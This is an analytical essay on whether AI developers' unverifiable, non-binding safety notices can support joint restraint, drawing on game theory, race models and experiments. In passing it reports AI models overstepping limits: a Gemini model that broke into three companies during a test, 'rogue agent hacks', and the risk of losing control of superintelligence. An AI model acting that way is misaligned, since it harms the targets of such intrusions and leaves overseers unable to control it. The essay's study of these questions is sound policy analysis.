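# Whether unverified safety communications between AI developers and regulators can support joint restraint

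## What is an unverified safety notice, and what is it meant to achieve?

A safety notice is a statement by an AI developer or a government about what advanced AI models can do, what tests have found, or when a developer means to hold a model back. Developers make these statements to governments, the public and one another. Much of what they announce is not binding, and outsiders cannot check it. Such notices still matter for joint restraint, in which two or more parties slow or withhold the development or release of AI, each because the others do so too. A developer that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, so it wants to know what they are doing, and their own announcements are often its only evidence.

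On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that no particular security incident prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay containing the announcement, Amodei (2026) presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a sign that it believes in principles he wants legislators to adopt.

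Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts, as the technology blog Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker*, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. A regulator or rival therefore cannot tell whether a company gave up six weeks or its training run would have slipped anyway. Outsiders also cannot work out how much progress Anthropic loses by waiting. The Russian magazine Профиль, in *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, points to a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some, though far from all, of the lost time.

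### Facts and intentions

The November notice covers steps Anthropic had already taken. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The notice also covers plans, such as the January start and moving more research into secure environments.

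A statement of fact ("this model failed a test") is true or false when the developer makes it, and the receiver has to judge whether the developer knows the truth and is telling it. With a statement of intention ("we will wait"), the receiver also has to consider that the developer might mean it sincerely but change its mind a month later when a competitor releases something better. A statement about past restraint is a statement of fact. Around the start of September 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). That claim could have been false, but Anthropic could not go back on it later, because it described something already done.

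Some intentions depend on facts that only the speaker can observe. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". To rely on that promise, a regulator would need to know what Anthropic believes and what evidence would change its mind. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he holds the belief or how he would find out that it was wrong.

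Proposals for joint restraint usually need both kinds of content. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a five-step scheme for developers of the most advanced models. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers receive notice of the dangerous capability and pause related work. Analysis and precautions follow, and work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds. The notice has to tell the other developers something they did not know and give each of them grounds to expect that the rest will stop. In the most modest version of the scheme, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it.

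### Non-binding and uncheckable

The November notice is both non-binding and unverifiable. A statement is non-binding if nobody can hold the sender to it through a court, a contract or a regulator's order. It is unverifiable if the receiver cannot find out whether it is true, or whether the sender has kept it. Many statements have only one of these properties, although people often treat them as the same complaint.

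Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing contained a legally binding statement that outsiders, including investors, could not check against the company's training calendar. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed delaying pretraining of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The statement was binding only in the sense that the company must answer for a falsehood, since a statement about the past cannot bind anyone's future conduct. Tech Trenches, which takes this to be the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and so accepts that Anthropic did move something.

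OpenAI's handling of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shows the reverse combination. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that OpenAI halted the rollout in September 2026 over its own researchers' safety concerns. Anyone can see whether the model is on sale, but OpenAI can restart the rollout. A government order can be both binding and visible. Fortune (2026) describes how export controls took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service for several weeks. Anthropic had to comply, and its customers could tell that it had.

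| | Outsiders can check it | Outsiders cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export controls | Anthropic's statement to investors that it had delayed pretraining |
| Non-binding | OpenAI's halt to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's announcement that its next pretraining run will wait until January |

Non-binding promises and uncheckable statements need different remedies. A commitment device makes a promise binding by penalizing a breach or making it impossible. Verification means that someone other than the sender checks the statement. A heavy fine for secret training achieves little if nobody can detect the training, but detection may achieve quite a lot even without a fine, because a developer that sees its rival resume training can resume too.

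Whether a statement can be checked also depends on who is checking. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine internal data and interview staff, so METR could check claims that a competitor could not. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public saw only part of the result. Game theorists use the term "verifiable information" for evidence that a sender can withhold but cannot falsify, because the receiver can check whatever it is shown. An authentic test log would qualify, but a chief executive's summary of it would not.

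### Talk as a move in a game

In economics, a game is a description of who makes choices, what each party can do, what each knows, and how much each values every possible result. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Private information is anything relevant that one party knows and another does not. For example, in September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Whatever Google knew about the intrusions before that disclosure was private information, which no rival or regulator could take into account.

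Cheap talk is communication that is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked, which places it in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that it can still be useful, because people act on what they are told and those actions affect the speaker. In its example, a company called Rayco is about to hire Sally and thinks her ability is equally likely to be high or low. If Sally has high ability and gets the demanding job, she gains 2 and Rayco gains 1. If she has low ability and gets the undemanding job, she gains 1 and Rayco gains 3. A mismatch gives both of them nothing. Sally tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco believes her because a mismatch would hurt her too.

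If one number changes, so that Sally gains 2 from the demanding job even when her ability is low, she will claim high ability whatever the truth is. Rayco knows this, so it learns nothing from her claim. It falls back on its initial guess and offers the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. Sally can make the same claim just as easily in both versions, but in the second she no longer wants Rayco to be right about her ability if it is low. A developer is in Sally's original position if it would itself suffer when a regulator misjudged a model. If it wants permission to release the model regardless of what its tests found, it is in her second position, and the regulator should give its reassurances little weight.

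Talk can fail even when interests are shared. If Rayco has decided to ignore Sally, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she doesn't, Rayco is right to ignore them. This outcome, in which messages carry no information and are ignored, is called an uninformative or "babbling" equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when two people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, since listeners ordinarily start from a statement's literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

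Sally's case involves one speaker and one listener. Developers also have to decide whether to race each other or hold back, and two standard games describe that choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a race. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races.

### What the regulator can do

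A regulator that receives safety notices may be able to impose a delay on everyone, only relay messages between developers, or only listen.

Advocates of "pacing the frontier" generally want a regulator to have the power to impose delay. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. If every developer must wait, none has to trust the others to do so voluntarily. But the regulator still has to decide how long the wait should be, and the developers know more than it does about the danger. According to Fortune, American officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after they determined that its capabilities resembled those that had triggered the restrictions on Anthropic. They could not have made that judgement without information about the model.

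*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) works out how much binding authority helps when one party has all the information. Its model fits a regulator and a single developer. The danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants a delay equal to the danger, and the developer wants a delay shorter by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. (In the paper, the informed party wants more rather than less, but the problem is mathematically equivalent.) Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the delay it wants and the delay it gets. The regulator can commit in advance to any rule for setting the delay from the developer's reports.

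The best rule is a minimum delay equal to the bias, *b*, with the developer free to choose anything longer. Suppose the bias is 0.2. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.9 then waits 0.7, which is too short for the regulator, while one whose model has a danger of 0.1 waits 0.2, which is too long. If the bias exceeds 1/2, the regulator does best to ignore reports and fix the delay at 1/2. Even a regulator that can order any delay therefore gets the length wrong in nearly every case, because it cannot make the developer's report more honest than the developer's interests allow.

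A regulator that relays messages has no such authority, but it can hear from each developer in private and choose what to pass on. In the model of Goltsman and colleagues, a mediator who merely forwards the report adds nothing, since the informed party could have sent it directly. The best mediator makes the report less precise and adds some randomness to the advice. This works better than direct communication when the bias is between 1/8 and 1/2. Below that range direct communication does equally well, and above it neither conveys any information.

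When several parties hold private information, confidentiality is itself useful. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies disputes that may end in conflict. It finds that a mediator without enforcement powers can do as well, on average, as an arbitrator who has them, provided that the disputants can confide in the mediator. Simple protocols of direct talk cannot match this. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) includes a case in which rival firms set prices and each has private knowledge of its own demand. Under certain conditions, their public announcements carry no information because every firm prefers to send the same message whatever it knows, but a mediator can still get informative reports from them. Both results concern what is possible in equilibrium, and both assume a mediator that everyone trusts. An AI regulator would have to earn that trust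 from companies with secrets to protect.

If the regulator can only listen, each developer must still decide whether to hold back, even if every company reports its test results with complete honesty. The regulator can neither restrain a developer's rivals nor tell it what they have reported. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark argued that developers are more likely to take safety precautions if they are confident that their competitors will do the same, and that many feel unable to take them for fear that others will beat them to market. Anthropic's filing for its listing supports the same point, at least on thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which is that beyond admitting outside evaluators, the company will not pace itself unless the whole industry does. Anthropic disclosed in the same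 filing a delay that it had made alone, which qualifies that reading, but delaying alone for about a month is a much smaller commitment than open-ended restraint while others continue.

### Three tests for a notice

An unverified notice has to get through three tests if it is to support joint restraint:

1. Does the receiver believe it?
2. Does believing it make restraint attractive?
3. Does restraint then survive the temptation to cheat?

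Belief depends mainly on what the sender stands to gain from a false statement, as it did for Sally. But even a notice that is believed may not encourage restraint. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay announced in November, so a rival that believed the notice would learn of no new danger in its own models that might make it want to wait. It would learn that a competitor would more or less stand still for six weeks, in an industry where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The rival could reasonably take that as a reason to hurry. A believed report that a certain kind of model had slipped out of its developer's control might instead persuade the rival to wait, if it was about to train a model of the same kind.

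The third test applies even when every developer has come to prefer joint restraint to a race. In a stag hunt, that preference is nearly enough to sustain restraint, because a developer that is confident the others are waiting does not want to move first. The danger is that it loses that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same developer gains by resuming work in secret, and gains most when its rivals have believed its promise to wait.

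## How does the level of danger change the incentive to hold back?

A race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending partly on how dangerous racing is. Even if the prize for winning stays the same, a developer has less reason to rush if it expects a rushed model to end in disaster. A small numerical game shows where the incentive changes.

### A race game with a chance of catastrophe

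Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. These numbers are illustrative and stand for everything the developers value. Each developer that races also has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0.

A lone racer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it gets 5(1 − *p*) and its rival gets 1 − *p*. If both race, both must avoid catastrophe, and each gets 2(1 − *p*)² on average. A developer therefore faces these payoffs:

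| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 − *p* |
| Race | 5(1 − *p*) | 2(1 − *p*)² |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when 5(1 − *p*) > 3, so *p* must be below 0.4. If the rival races, racing is better when 2(1 − *p*)² > 1 − *p*. Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives 2(1 − *p*) > 1, so *p* must be below 0.5.

Below 0.4, then, racing is better in both cases, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.4 and 0.5 it is better only against a racing rival, as in a stag hunt. Above 0.5 holding back is best whatever the rival does. One value from each range gives:

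| *p* | Both hold back | Lone racer | Lone racer's rival | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 4.50 | 0.90 | 1.62 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.45 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.55 | 0.61 | Stag hunt |
| 0.60 | 3 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.32 | Holding back is always best |

Developers hold back only when the danger is very high. Each prefers to race whenever *p* is below 0.4, the value at which two racing developers have a 64% chance of causing a catastrophe between them.

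The thresholds of 0.4 (1 − 3/5) and 0.5 (1 − 1/2) come from the payoffs. If a developer got 10 instead of 5 for racing alone, it would race against a restrained rival until *p* reached 0.7. Between 0.5 and 0.7, each developer would then want to do the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken. Because 0.4 depends on the chosen payoffs, it is not an estimate for real AI development.

### What a report of danger can change

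Suppose both developers think *p* is 0.2, and then a report convinces them that it is 0.45. Their prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each will hold back if it expects the other to. If the report convinced them that *p* was 0.6, both would hold back without any promise. But if it raised both estimates from 0.05 to 0.3, they would still race, even though they would think racing six times as dangerous as before. Each developer gains when its rival holds back, so each has a motive to exaggerate the danger.

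Disagreement about *p* can undo the effect. Suppose developer A thinks *p* is 0.45 and developer B thinks it is 0.2. B will race whatever A does. A would have matched B's restraint, but against a racing B it expects 0.61 from racing and 0.55 from holding back, so it races too. If A instead thinks *p* is 0.6, it holds back alone and B gets a clear lead. Even agreement may not be enough. If both think *p* is 0.45 but A wrongly believes B thinks it is 0.2, A will race. Both developers therefore need to believe the report, and each needs to know that the other believes it.

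A developer also has to think that the report applies to its own work. Suppose its own racing has danger *p* and its rival's has danger *q*. Against a racing rival, it gets 1 − *q* by holding back and 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) by racing. Both payoffs include the factor 1 − *q*, so the rival's danger reduces them in the same proportion and does not affect the choice.

### Shared and private risk

The risk of catastrophe in this game is shared, because a catastrophe destroys both developers' payoffs even if only one raced. If the risk were private, only the developer that raced would lose its payoff. Both thresholds would stay the same, since each developer already weighs the danger its own racing poses to itself and ignores the harm to others. At *p* = 0.3, a lone racer expects 3.5 instead of 3 and so prefers to race, but its rival's expected payoff falls from 3 to 0.7. With private risk, the rival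 would get 1.

Shared risk therefore gives a developer more reason to warn its rivals. At *p* = 0.6, a developer that is holding back raises its own payoff from 0.4 to 3 by persuading a rival not to race, compared with 1 to 3 under private risk. A regulator also has a stronger case for intervening, because a racing developer puts others at risk without their consent.

### Knowing the danger and knowing a rival's strength

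A developer may privately know that its model is dangerous or that it is about to overtake everyone else. Both facts matter to a rival, but information about danger affects the race differently from information about capability.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of capability information. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so caution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, called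 enmity, is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings. In one, no team knows any capability, even its own. In another, each knows only its own. In the last, all capabilities are public. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster in two examples:

| | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 |
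|---|---|---|
| No capability known | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability known | 33% | 56% |
| All capabilities known | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance about capabilities is always safest in the model, but public knowledge can be safer or more dangerous than private knowledge. When capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. In equilibrium, its safety level is its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1, so with enmity 1 a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams neglect safety and strong ones are more careful. The winner is then reckless only if every team is weak, which becomes less likely as the possible range of capability grows. When both enmity and that range are low, however, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

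Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a lead only improves the odds of winning, and a parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much. A state that leads by 0.1 in performance wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and almost always if *m* is 60. Low decisiveness represents the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows which line of research will work, while high decisiveness represents a race to improve a technology that is already well understood.

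When states publish their capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners would probably not change the winner. Those that discover they are close together compete harder, because a small sacrifice of safety might decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, with enmity of 0.9, the two are equally risky at *m* = 6. Openness is safer below that value, and secrecy is safer above it. *Racing to the Precipice* covers the extreme case in which any lead is decisive, which helps explain its greater concern about openness.

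*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a similar conclusion about large gaps using a related model. In that model, if the rivalry is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both the winner's and the loser's tests can cause a disaster, as in the numerical game. Each state then benefits less from its own caution and chooses less of it. When no capability is known, enmity is 0.9, and both states contribute equally to safety, the safety level under their formula is 55% of what it is when only the winner's tests can cause a disaster, unless caution is already complete in that case.

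The paper's historical cases include an unverified boast. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built faster rather than concede the race. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles against the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The paper argues that the Americans might have backed down if the Soviets had proved their claim. That is hard to establish from one case, particularly since the Soviet satellite Sputnik did prove a Soviet lead that same month and also spurred the Americans on. The paper accounts for Sputnik by treating the two countries as close competitors in space. Its cases were chosen to illustrate the model and don't test it independently.

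Neither model is much help in judging a safety notice about danger, because both assume that everyone already knows how caution reduces the chance of disaster and that whatever the parties learn about capabilities is true. The models are more useful for judging a notice about pace or progress, such as Anthropic's in November. Such a notice could make developers less careful when they are close together and a small lead matters a great deal.

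Many test reports reveal both danger and capability. If a model breaks into a company's network, that is evidence that it is hard to control and also that it is good at hacking. Suppose such a report raises everyone's estimate of *p* from 0.3 to 0.45, which would normally turn the game into a stag hunt. If everyone also concludes from the report that a lone racer would get 6 instead of 5, racing against a restrained rival is worth 3.3 and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that wants its warning to slow others down should therefore describe the failure as fully as it can while revealing as little as possible about how it built the model.

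### An experiment on an uncertain threshold

All these models assume that people know the odds and respond to them correctly. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people behave when a group must cooperate to avoid a shared catastrophe. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play in groups of ten and did not mention climate change to them. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost a further sum. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, knowing that neither was binding.

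In the simplest version, every member lost €15 unless the group reached 150 chips. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine students contributed their shares, the tenth had good reason to do the same, because spending €6 avoided a €15 loss. In another version, uncertainty about the threshold turned this coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, so once the group had passed 100, each extra chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to each member, or €0.20 with the chip's ordinary return. An expensive chip was therefore worth €2 to the group as a whole but only €0.20 to its buyer, who paid €1 for it.

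The students' behavior roughly matched this arithmetic. When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. When it was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that catastrophe was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it. Half the groups in each set also faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20 per person, which made no significant difference.

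The pledges did not predict the failure. When both the threshold and the loss were known, students pledged 14.7 chips on average and contributed 15.1. When only the threshold was uncertain, they pledged 15.8 and contributed 7.7. In the groups that knew the threshold, 98% of students gave at least as much as they had pledged. In the groups that did not, 82% gave less than they had pledged if the loss was known, and 75% did if it was not. These unenforced promises were reliable only when keeping them served the people who made them. Even with a known threshold, two groups failed to avoid catastrophe, each because one student gave far less than pledged.

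For AI, this suggests that a notice helps more by identifying where the danger begins than by describing how terrible a catastrophe would be. The notice need not locate that point exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that groups tend to succeed when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fail when it is large. Research reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also found that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold at all. But the students were not racing each other, so those who contributed less kept some money without overtaking anyone. An AI developer may well be more tempted not to cooperate.

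### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) did include a race. Its analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in each round. Against a Safe opponent, Unsafe earned 2.4 and Safe earned 1; against an Unsafe opponent, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

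A player who won or tied could still lose everything it had earned to a setback, and choosing Unsafe more often made a setback more likely. The risk was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. One player's setback took nothing from the other, so the experiment did not directly test how people act when their recklessness endangers everyone.

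Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. A separate measure of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The 10% version, which the researchers added later, did produce more Unsafe play than the other two.

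A 90% risk may have had so little effect because the rules let a player win by taking only a small part of it. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and ends up with 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and ends up with about 99 units on average. In the numerical game, a developer must take the whole risk or none of it. Real developers can skip a single precaution, so the experiment may be more realistic in this respect.

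The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. The clearest finding is that people copied their opponents. In the fullest analysis, if a player in an average race position had just played Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised that player's odds of playing Unsafe in the next round by roughly 80%.

The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. The effect applies when both players have just played Safe, and it is statistically significant in only one specification in the main table, with a *p*-value of 0.048 (a measure of how easily chance could produce such a result, unrelated to the *p* of the race game). A similar specification that leaves out first-round choices gives 0.113. In a simpler one, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández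 Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and do not establish causes. The results give a developer some reason to expect visible recklessness to spread, but less reason to expect rivals to become reckless because they are losing.

### Is a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would be a stag hunt, which they also call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who favour racing: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival.

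They derive three dangers from these assumptions. First, a rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy might attack before the project was finished. Second, the state might lose control of its own system. This risk grows with the military advantage, because AI could outclass every other military and every other AI only if it improved extremely fast. Third, whoever controlled the system could overpower the state's democratic institutions. They conclude that each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do so, because racing is so dangerous.

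In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so modest trust would be enough.

The 0 means that defeat by a rival is as bad as any catastrophe. If the numerical race game also gave the loser 0 instead of 1, racing would always be the better answer to a racing rival, and every value of *p* between 0.4 and 1 would produce a stag hunt. No level of danger short of certainty would make a state hold back regardless of what the other did. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. If governments agreed with him, a high enough *p* would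 stop them from racing even against a rival who raced.

Katzke and Futerman's argument needs more than the "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political breakdown that they say is enough. A danger of 0.1 is hardly negligible, yet in the numerical game a state that races alone still gets 4.5, well above the 3 it would get from joint restraint. Their conclusion holds at low levels of danger only if winning brings a state little beyond protection from the other side's victory. If governments also want the wealth and power that superintelligence might bring, the danger has to be much greater before they prefer to hold back.

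One of their examples illustrates both possibilities. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad. A government that cares only about survival will build. The same government would abstain if an assurance from China cut the 20% to below 10%. But if it also valued winning for its own sake, even a completely reliable Chinese promise might not be enough.

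The obvious reply to the trust-dilemma argument is therefore that decision-makers may think *p* is low, whatever its true value. Public rhetoric is consistent with this reply but doesn't prove it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and describes his administration's promise to remove regulatory barriers to winning. Leaders who talk this way may consider the danger small, or they may consider it large but fear a Chinese victory more, as in the example of the 10% and 20% risks. Evidence of danger would have more influence on leaders who consider the danger small, and reassurance about China would have more influence on those who fear a Chinese victory more.

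Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They also point out that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In the numerical game, if Washington put *p* at 0.05 and Beijing put it at 0.45, both would race, although Beijing would have held back if it had expected Washington to do the same.

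## When should a regulator believe a developer's report of danger?

A report of danger can help turn a race into joint restraint only if people believe it. The developer usually sees the evidence first because it runs the tests. It may want the regulator to think its model is safer than the tests suggest, so the regulator has to decide how much to discount what the developer reports.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of this problem. One person has private information and sends a message to another, who then makes a decision that affects both. Goltsman and colleagues build on this model, so the same example applies here. The regulator wants a delay equal to the danger, now called *t*, and the developer, whose bias is *b*, wants a delay of *t* − *b*. Each side again loses the square of the difference between the actual delay and the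 delay it wants.

Crawford and Sobel's regulator hears the report, judges how dangerous the AI model probably is, and then sets the delay it thinks best, whereas the regulator in that later model commits to a rule in advance.

The developer also dislikes a delay that is too short. This assumption fits better when the regulator sets a single delay for the whole industry, because a developer cannot make its rivals wait longer. It would make little sense if the delay were only a minimum for the developer's own model, since the developer could report no danger and then wait as long as it liked.

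### Why reports collapse into ranges

Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the regulator takes every report literally. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.6 wants a delay of 0.55, and gets it by reporting 0.55. Every other developer would understate its model's danger in the same way. If the regulator responded by adding 0.05 to each report, developers would understate the danger by 0.1 instead. No equilibrium has fully honest reports, however small the bias.

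Vaguer reports can still be honest. If the developer can choose only between a few widely spaced messages, understating the danger means accepting a much shorter delay, perhaps shorter than the developer itself wants. Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium works this way. The possible values of *t* divide into ranges, and the developer reveals only which range its model is in. With a bias of 0.05, the most informative equilibrium has three messages:

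| Message | Danger | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| "Limited danger" | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| "Serious danger" | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
| "Extreme danger" | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

The regulator sets the delay at the midpoint of the reported range, its best guess of the danger. A developer at a cut-point must be indifferent between the messages on either side. With a danger of 0.533, it wants a delay of 0.483, which is 0.217 above the shorter delay and 0.217 below the longer one. With a danger of 0.867, it wants a delay of 0.817, which is 0.117 from both 0.7 and 0.933. A developer with slightly less danger prefers the shorter delay and one with slightly more prefers the longer, so no developer gains by reporting the wrong range.

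For this indifference to hold at every cut-point, each range must be narrower than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 when the bias *b* is 0.05. If *N* ranges shrink at that rate and add up to 1, the narrowest is 1/*N* − 2(*N* − 1)*b* wide. This width is positive only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. With a bias of 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. Ten messages would require a bias below 0.006. Two require a bias below 1/4, so at 1/4 or more the developer's report conveys nothing.

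The three messages reduce the regulator's average loss to 0.016, from 0.083 if it hears nothing. The developer's loss falls by the same amount. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory that, with these preferences, both sides always prefer the more informative equilibrium. A biased developer would therefore do better if the regulator could trust it more.

An uninformative equilibrium and one with only two messages also exist. Wolitzky describes a test for choosing among the equilibria, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel. An equilibrium passes if a developer with the most dangerous possible model would not gain by revealing the danger. That developer wants a delay of 0.95, and the regulator would set a delay of 1 if it knew the danger. If the regulator ignores all messages and sets a delay of 0.5, the developer would rather reveal the danger. The same is true with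 two messages, where the longer delay is 0.8. With three messages the longest delay is 0.933, which is closer to 0.95 than 1 is, so only the three-message equilibrium passes. The test assumes that the regulator has no reason to doubt a report of maximum danger, because the developer wants less delay than the regulator does.

Longer consultations help a little. Wolitzky works through an example of Krishna and Morgan's in which the bias is 0.1. Adapted to a developer that wants less delay, the example begins with the developer saying whether the danger is above 0.8. If it says yes, the regulator sets a delay of 0.9. If it says no, talks continue with probability 5/9, and the developer then says whether the danger is above 0.6. The regulator sets a delay of 0.7 if the answer is yes and 0.3 if it is no. If the talks break off instead, the regulator sets 0.4. Developers with very dangerous models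 admit it at the start because they don't want to risk a delay as short as 0.4. The regulator's average loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

### Why warnings are more precise than reassurances

In the three-message equilibrium, "extreme danger" narrows *t* to a range 0.133 wide, while "limited danger" covers more than half of all possible models, including some with a danger of 0.5. A developer that wants less delay has little reason to exaggerate, so its strongest warning is roughly accurate. A report of "limited danger" could come from a developer with a harmless model or from one that would rather not mention a moderate problem.

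The difference grows with the bias. At a bias of 0.2, only two messages are possible, and the cut-point between them is 0.9. The developer reassures the regulator about nine models in ten, and the regulator responds with a delay of 0.45, close to the 0.5 it would have chosen without a report. A warning raises the delay to 0.95. A regulator facing such a developer should act quickly on a warning but give almost no weight to a reassurance.

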